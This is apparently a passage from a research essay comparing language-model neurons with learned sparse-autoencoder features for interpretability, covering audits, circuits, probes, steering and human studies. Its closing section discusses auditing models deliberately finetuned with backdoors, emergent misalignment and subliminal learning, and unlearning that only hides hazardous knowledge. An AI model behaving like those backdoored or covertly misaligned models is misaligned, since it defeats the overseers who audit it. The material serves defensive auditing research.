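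These rereadings only take away evidence for superposition. A retraining experiment in the same essay provides evidence against it. Cammarata trained InceptionV1 again with ordinary architectural improvements of the kind that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, it should have remained, because the new network had no more neurons and the same images to learn from. (The inference isn't airtight, since a different architecture may also change how many features the last layer has to carry.)

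He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, the small networks should instead have packed more unrelated things together.

It is less clear whether this carries over to language models. Merging two kinds of car does little harm to an image classifier's predictions, because most of what it must predict about them is the same. Merging two word pairs with different continuations does more harm to a language model's predictions, and Gurnee and colleagues found overlapping codes for word pairs in Pythia.

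### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons in current models respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things, each related to something it already detects. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were developing in the same way.

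Knowing one of a neuron's meanings narrows the search for the others if the meanings grew out of one another, but it is almost no help if the network combines features only because they don't interfere.

However, relatedness weakens along a chain. "iy" is part of "diy", and "diy" abbreviates "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither spelling nor meaning. A long enough chain could connect almost any two things, and people are good at inventing the links. One safeguard is to check training checkpoints, since the intermediate meaning has to appear before the final one. Another would be to ask people to connect two meanings taken from different neurons. If they succeeded nearly as often as with two meanings of the same neuron, a plausible connection would be weak evidence.

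### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, the essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, though many also have minor offshoots close to it. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

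Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would still number 40,000 to 80,000.

The result depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly add related things like these, rather than making the neuron illegible. In sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations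 are counted. That is a weaker property than having one main job, and the samples were small.

An auditor must also choose what "strong" means. Suppose one neuron is active on 1 token in 10,000, always about the Titanic, while another is active on 1 token in 10. If "strong" means the top 1% of tokens, the first neuron is inactive on 99% of the tokens in its sample, so it looks meaningless. The second neuron's sample contains only the strongest tenth of its activity, so it may look cleaner than it is. A threshold at some fraction of each neuron's maximum avoids this problem but makes the result depend on a few extreme values. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's natural range and opposes standardising the rule across neurons. That is reasonable for studying one neuron, but it makes an overall percentage harder to reproduce.

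The audit's tools also made errors. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because it often fires just before "boat", and the tool examined only the preceding text. Such errors make neurons look less readable than they are. A description broad enough to cover two unrelated jobs would make a neuron look more readable than it is.

Other researchers stress the variety in neurons' activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to break a neuron's activations into simple components, group these into modes and revise each explanation against the neuron's real activations. These explanations correlate significantly better with the activations than explanations written in one pass, and the researchers conclude that the neurons have hidden polysemanticity. This contradicts the 90% figure less directly than it seems to, because an explanation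 with several parts would also fit the Titanic neuron better, even if its responses to voyages and steam engines come from a single function.

### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model needs most of its neurons' activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that is always on. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average.

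An arbitrary set of axes would not allow this. If we rotated the 4,096 activations at random, their values would roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the total squared size, so removing the rest would destroy most of the signal. The result is good evidence that the neurons are special axes for the model, but it doesn't show whether a person can read them.

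The average loss can also hide damage to particular skills. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning by putting back double-negative activations, the small ones that occur when g·x and u·x are both negative. Activations of this kind promoted "again" in OLMo, so a rule that keeps only the largest activations may remove useful ones.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result holds for other models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons,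 so it still needs about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For anyone trying to explain a prediction, the number matters more than the share. Nobody could read 286,000 labels for one token, even if every label were correct. But these counts cover everything the model does at a token, and most questions concern one behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama. Part of the rise may also come from the test's 2.9% limit, which is stricter in absolute terms for larger models because their losses are lower. The loss may rise by 0.087 nats in a model that starts at 3 nats, but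 by only 0.058 in one that starts at 2.

The same study corrects the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and didn't count its neurons as either kept or removed. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. (These percentages imply a shared expert of about 500 neurons per layer, since 820 out of 4,600 is about 18%.) When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. That is still sparse, and well below the share for any Gemma, but it is about one and a half times the headline figure.

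Expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, so much of their apparent clarity came from the grouping. The check doesn't yet cover Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Even if the result held there, that model's neurons would be no harder to read, because an expert only receives what the router sends it. But it would be a mistake to expect the same clarity from a dense model.

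### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues decide whether a neuron's firings belong together by looking first at what the neuron does and only second at whether the texts are similar. For each firing, they trace which upstream neurons drive the neuron and which downstream neurons use its output, which gives a small subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 passages. In 90 of them, neurons P and Q drive it and neuron R uses its output. In the other 10, neuron S drives it and neuron T uses its output. The neuron then has two modes, even if a reader can't see what separates the passages.

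Most neurons had one mode, or one whose causal effect was much larger than the others'. The rest had a few, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado". The modes might be related because the words share an ending or because Colorado has tornadoes, but neither fact is evidence of why the neuron has both. A subcircuit can help by showing whether the neuron receives information about spelling or about the weather. But the number of modes the algorithm finds also depends on how different two subcircuits must be before it separates them.

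The study includes random directions as a baseline, which is important because annotators had found patterns for most random directions in BERT. A clear pattern in a neuron's firings is therefore evidence in favour of neurons only to the extent that random directions lack such patterns.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. In the detection test, a judge model that saw only the description had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time. The test is fairly easy because the other text is random. A judge could recognise passages about Colorado from the description "American places", even though the neuron might not fire for any other state. The score would also be much less informative for a neuron that rarely fires. If the judge makes 5% errors in each direction and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000,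 the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly identifies.

The simulation test is harder. A model predicts the neuron's activation at each token from the description, and these predictions replace the real values. Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73%. For example, if removing a neuron's strong activations raised the loss by 0.10 and the best achievable repair recovered 0.08, simulated values that recovered 0.058 would score 73%. Unlike the correlations of 2023, this score gives more weight to errors that affect the network's predictions. It applies to strong activations, above roughly the 97th percentile at the positive pole and below the 3rd at the negative pole, where they find that neurons have most of their influence. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens,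 which would be hard to do if the descriptions only summarised examples from that corpus.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that the choice of texts is of paramount importance. A main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes tests on sequences whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt.

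This objection deserves to be taken seriously, though it doesn't show that any of the descriptions are wrong. Some BERT units changed their apparent meaning between Quora and Wikipedia, and a safety team would particularly want to rely on the labels when the input is a jailbreak. The synthetic texts only partly address the objection, because an agent that starts from a description will write texts that fit it and is unlikely to find a second meaning.

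### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret neurons by their outputs. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, w, to the residual stream, so they call it a "context-gated steering vector". They read w with the J-lens, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes as an average over the outputs the model anticipates.

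Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the next word should begin the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it should name the author of the fourth Gospel. From its inputs alone, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The name can be read from the neuron's output weight vector w, but only after reversing the sign, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative and the neuron therefore subtracts w.

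In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is a test of superposition. In the scheme that represents 12 word pairs with nine neurons, each neuron must help represent four unrelated pairs, so its output vector should mix four unrelated things. If most neurons worked that way, the lens should often show mixtures.

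There are two reasons for caution. First, the J-lens works poorly in early layers, where Pythia's overlapping codes for word pairs were, so the test may be weakest where superposition is most likely. Second, "John" is one word but not obviously one concept. Someone monitoring a model for help with hacking needs to know whether "John" is the name of a password cracker or an evangelist, but this neuron has the same output for both and differs only in what activated it.

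Shone and Dunlap also address the objection that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is compatible with the logit lens failing in early layers, because the logit lens skips all the later layers, whereas a moved output still passes through the layers after its new position. It can therefore have a stable effect on the network's final output without already being in the form that the last step requires.

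The third objection is that models spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Redundancy alone could produce this. If five neurons each add 1 to the score of "John", and "John" scores 2.5 higher than the next name, removing any two of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing a third changes it. Shone and Dunlap add that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact reaches the output through several readable paths.

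This may help explain how Llama could store hundreds of facts per neuron without becoming unreadable. The "John" neuron is involved in two facts that share only their answer, yet one word still describes its output. A model could store many facts this way if it shared neurons between facts with a common answer or subject. But "related to the fact" is a loose standard, especially for a long list of neurons. A stricter test would be to hide the fact and ask someone to guess it from the neurons' labels.

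### Activation ranges and vocabulary channels

Even if a neuron has several meanings, it may be possible to separate them without training a dictionary. One method uses the size of the activation. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found that even the neurons most important for a concept consistently responded to other concepts too. But each concept's activations tended to fall within their own range, often distributed in a bell curve, with little overlap between concepts.

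Suppose a neuron's activation is about 2 for sports, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 4 for politics, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who checked only its strongest activations would find only politics. Changing only the values between 1.4 and 2.6 would affect nearly all of the sports activations and almost none of the politics activations, while zeroing the neuron would affect both. Haider and colleagues report that interventions on ranges controlled the target concept with substantially less damage to other concepts and to overall performance.

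However, the experiments show which activations a concept produces, while interpreting a neuron requires knowing which concept an activation indicates. If 0.1% of tokens are about sports, and the sports range includes 95% of them and 1% of all other tokens, only about 9% of the tokens in the range are about sports. Ranges are therefore more useful for distinguishing a few concepts known in advance than for labelling a neuron on open-ended text.

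The second method needs no text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, project a neuron's weight vector onto the model's vocabulary, which gives one score per token. They then calculate the kurtosis of these scores, which is the average of the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while a vector that raises one token in 100 and leaves the others unchanged has a kurtosis of about 98. Earlier work had identified some neurons in Llama-2-7B with single concepts, and the median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

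Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a nearby vector v with high kurtosis by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first part rewards concentration on a few tokens, and the rest penalises turning away from w. The result is a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

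To test the channels, a language model described each one, then wrote 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if its neuron responded significantly more to the matching examples. In two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% and 58% of channels passed, and in two layers of Gemma 2 2B, 46% and 47% did, compared with 17–25% by chance. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights disabled the matching activations and left the others mostly intact. In direct comparisons, descriptions assembled from the channels won two to three times as often as those from methods based on activations.

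ROTATE makes 50 attempts whether a neuron has one meaning or 30, so the number of channels does not measure polysemanticity. It therefore cannot show that each neuron has dozens of meanings, which would conflict with Shone and Dunlap's 1%. Many descriptions also failed the test, and those that passed may be closely related, like the Titanic and other voyages. A reader who looks only at the top few tokens of an output vector will see its main content, while ROTATE deliberately hides those tokens to look for weaker channels. Removing these channels from the neuron's weights one at a time would measure how much they change the model's predictions, and therefore whether they matter.

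### What counts as one thing?

The number of things the "John" neuron represents depends on how we count them. It represents two or more if we count the kinds of text that activate it, but only one if we count the words it promotes. If we count modes, the number depends on whether different neurons drive it for the password cracker and the Gospel, and on how finely the algorithm clusters. None of these counts is wrong, so a percentage of neurons with "one job" means little unless we know how the jobs were counted.

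Cammarata partly agrees. He notes that the 90% figure changes if similar idioms in two languages are grouped together, and says he included it because early readers felt lost without a rough number. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more. The retrained image models are better evidence on that question than the 90% figure, because they let researchers compare networks that differ in known ways.

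A more reproducible percentage would still be useful. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides any reading of a neuron into the stimuli, which are the inputs someone chose to show the model, and the arithmetic that turns the activations into a statement. It specifies the distribution of the stimuli in advance, measures how each neuron behaves on ordinary inputs, and repeats the reading with a second set of stimuli to measure how much it varies by chance. The method concerns concepts in computer code, but an audit like Cammarata's could take the same precautions and use raters who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron or a random direction. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

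Much of the public disagreement is about what such a result would achieve. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

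"A hunch" is too harsh a description of the retraining experiments, and the studies published after these reactions make it less apt for language models too. But Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's. Someone could know what each of a million neurons responds to without knowing how they jointly produce an answer. For example, labels for every neuron in Othello-GPT might not include the rule that a move must trap a line of discs. Cammarata acknowledges that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

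## Do neurons or learned features work better in direct comparisons?

A neuron can be easy to describe and still be poorly suited to a particular task. Researchers have compared neurons with learned features at tracing a behaviour, removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, detecting and steering concepts, producing explanations that people can follow, and finding hidden behaviours. Neither is better at all of these tasks. Several results also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as which of a model's numbers count as neurons.

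### Before and after the down projection

Learned features at first seemed far better than neurons for tracing a model's behavior. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the units behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Fewer than 100 SAE features recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half.

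However, the "neurons" in this experiment were coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs decomposed, namely the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The architecture gives those coordinates no special role. Arora and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks, using the same four types of sentence. They chose the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

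Only one matrix, the down projection, separates the two, and its columns are the neurons' output vectors. Suppose a plural subject raises one neuron's activation by 1. That changes a single number before the down projection, but afterwards the change is the neuron's whole output vector, spread over 4,096 coordinates. If each coordinate contributed equally to the choice of verb, a circuit would need 2,048 of them to keep half of that neuron's effect. The real ratio is smaller, presumably because output vectors are uneven and one coordinate can carry signals from many neurons.

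The attribution scores fit this account. Neurons had more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few neurons made up a large share of the total. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

The output coordinates are also a useful control, because ranking any large set of units by influence will turn up some influential ones, even if the axes are arbitrary. A small neuron circuit is informative because a circuit of arbitrary axes has to be much larger.

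### The RelP rule

When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The remaining gap closed when they used RelP, another attribution method.

RelP replaces the model with a simpler one that gives the same output on the current sentence. It freezes three things at their current values: the number that each normalisation step divides by, the attention pattern, and the factor σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in SiLU(z) = z × σ(z). If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, a neuron's score is

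score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered sentence) × ∂m/∂(activation),

where the altered sentence has a subject of the opposite number and the derivative comes from the simplified model. The simplified model only helps to choose the neurons. Arora and colleagues then test the chosen set by ablation in the original model.

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is the multiplication inside each gated neuron. If a neuron's gate value is 3 and its up value is 2, its activation is σ(3) × 3 × 2, or about 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.72. The gradient is 0.953 × 2 for the gate value and 0.953 × 3 for the up value, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives 5.72 both times. The credit adds up to about 11.4, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two values are multiplied, which Arora and colleagues call the half rule, and each value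 gets 2.86. Without this rule, credit passed back through ten MLP blocks would be 1,024 times too large, and neurons in early layers would look far too important.

The circuit of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness came from this method. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. It improved the results for SAE features on MLP outputs only slightly, and those for SAE features on the residual stream not at all. Part of the apparent weakness of neurons had therefore come from the method of ranking them. (RelP isn't better at everything. At ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, it was about level with a simpler gradient method.)

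This comparison uses the same model, sentences, ablation and method of choosing units for both neurons and SAE features. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where a larger dictionary made little difference. But counting units favours the SAEs in one respect, because an SAE's error term may count as a single unit in the circuit although it is a vector of thousands of numbers. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits did much worse without the residual stream's error terms. If we excluded error terms, or counted them by their size, hidden neurons might win this comparison outright.

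Circuit size doesn't measure readability, either. For example, the positive pole of neuron 4140 in layer 17 is the one for plural nouns, but its automated description is about words indicating qualities or categories. Someone who had only the descriptions might not guess that this circuit handles grammatical number. The number of connections is another problem. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

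### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a different model answers this question, and found separate groups of features for the two steps.

RelP selected 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those from the transcoder study. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for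 example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In a test of 50 questions of this kind, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

The steering results are good evidence that these neurons matter on these questions. The match with the transcoder groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions and already knew which groups to expect. A stricter test would be to give all 257 descriptions to someone who had never seen the transcoder study. The comparison is also not quite direct, because the two studies used different models. Training transcoders on Llama and tracing the same 50 questions with both neurons and transcoder features would make it direct.

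### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether learned features can help remove a cue that a classifier should ignore. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could separate them equally well by gender or by profession. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

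The researchers' method, SHIFT, finds the SAE features the classifier relies on, shows them to a person, and ablates those the person judges irrelevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 features in the circuit, including some that promote words associated with women. They tried the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

To compare features and neurons without relying on human judgement, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 of each that contributed most to predicting gender. This gives the neurons an advantage over SHIFT, which never uses the labels in that data.

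| Treatment | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
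| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would have a gender accuracy of about 50%. We can also calculate how often the classifier gets the profession right for male nurses and female professors, for whom the two cues conflict. For everyone else, an answer is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both, so only the conflicting cases create a gap between the two accuracies. Subtracting gender accuracy from profession accuracy and adding 50 percentage points gives 24.5% for the original classifier, 52.3% after removing neurons and 84.5% after removing the features chosen by reading.

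Retraining the classifier on the same biased data still raised its profession accuracy to 93.1%. Most of the gender information was gone, so the classifier had to learn from what remained.

The researchers removed the same number of neurons as features, but the neurons were again coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs decompose, and they were set to their averages while features were set to zero. Rerunning the test with hidden neurons and RelP could change the result, since those two changes closed the gap for subject-verb agreement. The result might not change completely, because SHIFT also needs a person to recognise which units concern gender, and Arora and colleagues' automated descriptions suggest that recognising them could be difficult.

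Concept bottleneck probing, a baseline that uses neither neurons nor learned features, trains the classifier only on how closely a text's representation matches a set of concept vectors. Its accuracy was 83.3% for profession and 60.1% for gender, which is better than removing neurons but worse than SHIFT. It also needs someone to choose the concepts beforehand. Because SHIFT doesn't, it might reveal a cue nobody had suspected, such as the hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Gender is a fairly easy test of this ability, because most people would suspect it anyway.

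### Detecting a concept with and without labels

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should make good detectors, especially when training examples are scarce, because picking the right feature should take fewer examples than learning thousands of weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

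For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token. They also trained SAE probes that could use only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then asked whether a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to new test data would do better with SAE probes among the options.

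With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would be slightly lower than if SAE probes were not an option. Adding a weaker method can lower test performance because that method can do best on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class much rarer than the other, or corrupting the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

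The features' descriptions did help with diagnosis. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in another language. The eight features that differed most between the classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were, and keeping only the top one raised the probe's AUC by 0.024 (AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one).

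This study is often cited as evidence against SAEs, and fairly, but it isn't evidence that neurons work better. Its baseline, a logistic regression, learns a direction and penalises the squared length of its weights. Rotating the activations would leave its predictions unchanged, so individual coordinates have no special role. The result shows that, given labels, a probe that can use any direction beats one limited to a few named features. To compare features with neurons, we would have to restrict a probe to 16 hidden neurons chosen in the same way as the 16 features.

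Named units are most naturally used for detection without labels. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models. The choice relied on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and what the J-lens shows about its output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

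I think training a classifier is normally the better choice when labelled examples are available. Without them, the model's own neurons can still provide useful detectors with no training. The most important comparison for choosing between neurons and learned features is with an SAE feature that the same agent picks from the same kind of description. If that feature detected harmful text much better than the neurons, training the dictionary might be worthwhile.

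### Steering

Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding the output vectors of chosen neurons, and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Arora and colleagues cite, even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. Matching an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that neurons steer well, much weaker than matching a vector trained on labelled examples of the desired behaviour.

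Steering comparisons also need to hold side effects fixed. Almost any vector will produce more of a behaviour if we add enough of it, but the text becomes less coherent. Suppose one vector produces the behaviour in 80% of responses and leaves 90% of them fluent, while another produces it in 90% and leaves 60% fluent. Either could score higher overall, depending on how the benchmark combines the two measures. A written instruction to the model is another important baseline, since it needs neither a dictionary nor a list of neurons.

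### What people can recognise

In two studies, people judged units from image classifiers, and alternatives to neurons did better in both. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 participants on ResNet50 and VGG16. A unit counted as interpretable if people could recognise a common pattern in the images that activate it most and find the same pattern in new images. Dictionary elements did better than neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when the researchers compared dictionary elements.

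*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For example, if three neurons always rise and fall together, one component captures their shared movement. The most important components described the network's activity more completely than the most important neurons did, and participants in a user study found the components more interpretable.

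The user study is the more informative part of this result, because any measure of completeness based on variance favours principal components by construction. The leading components capture at least as much variance as any other set of the same number of perpendicular directions. The user study is also relevant to superposition. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so their advantage can't come from separating more concepts than the layer has neurons. It seems more likely that AlexNet has interpretable directions that don't line up with its neurons.

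Architecture may partly explain why these results differ from the recent ones on language models. Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable by retraining the network with a more modern design. AlexNet and VGG16 are old designs, and problems that build up in late layers would explain why the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. ResNet50 fits this explanation less well because it already has the shortcut connections that help deep networks learn. Running Colin and colleagues' experiment on both the original and the retrained InceptionV1 would test the explanation directly. If architecture is responsible, most of the dictionary's advantage should disappear in the retrained network.

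The studies also define success differently. Colin and colleagues look at the images that activate a unit, Shone and Dunlap at what a neuron adds to the output, and Tigges and colleagues at the circuits it takes part in. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel would probably fail a test of whether its strongest inputs look alike, but its output is easy to name. Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents as judges, which could run experiments on a neuron, while participants in the image studies had only the pictures they were shown.

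The difference between images and text doesn't fully explain the mixed results, because people have also preferred learned features in language models. Crowdworkers rated the SAE features of Pythia-70M as significantly more interpretable than its neurons, although those neurons were again only coordinates. The rater of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer preferred learned features to true hidden neurons. Neurons did well in studies with larger, gated models and newer methods of description, and we can't yet tell which of these matters more. It would help to show people hidden neurons, SAE features and random directions from one recent language model, without telling them which is which.

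### Planted behaviours and known features

People can agree that a unit is coherent even if the model doesn't use it, or fail to understand a unit that the model does use. Experimenters can avoid this problem by testing methods on models for which they already know some of the features used.

Shone and Dunlap found that comparing each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron of the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They used models that researchers had deliberately finetuned to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which make a model act differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. A third group came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it. In a separate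 case study, the comparison suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

Neurons are easier than SAE features to match between a base model and its finetuned version. Finetuning normally keeps the architecture, so neuron 2760 of layer 28 has an obvious counterpart in the base model. Features from SAEs trained separately on each model have no such correspondence, and an SAE trained only on the base model may have no feature for something the finetuned model has learned. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions written for the base model should often remain useful.

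Other auditing tools use neither neurons nor learned features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents that used these descriptions did better than the baselines on a benchmark for investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and they could succeed even without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

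We can't rank the two approaches from these results, because the auditors had different information. Shone and Dunlap's comparison needs the weights of the base model. Natural language autoencoders don't need that comparison, but they require training two large models first. A useful test would give all auditors the same misaligned model, time and access, except for one who could only talk to the model. If that auditor found the misaligned behaviour as often as the others, we would learn little about neurons or learned features from the test.

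Experimenters who plant a behaviour in a model, such as a backdoor, also don't know which neurons or directions implement it. An auditor can therefore find the behaviour using units that merely correlate with it.

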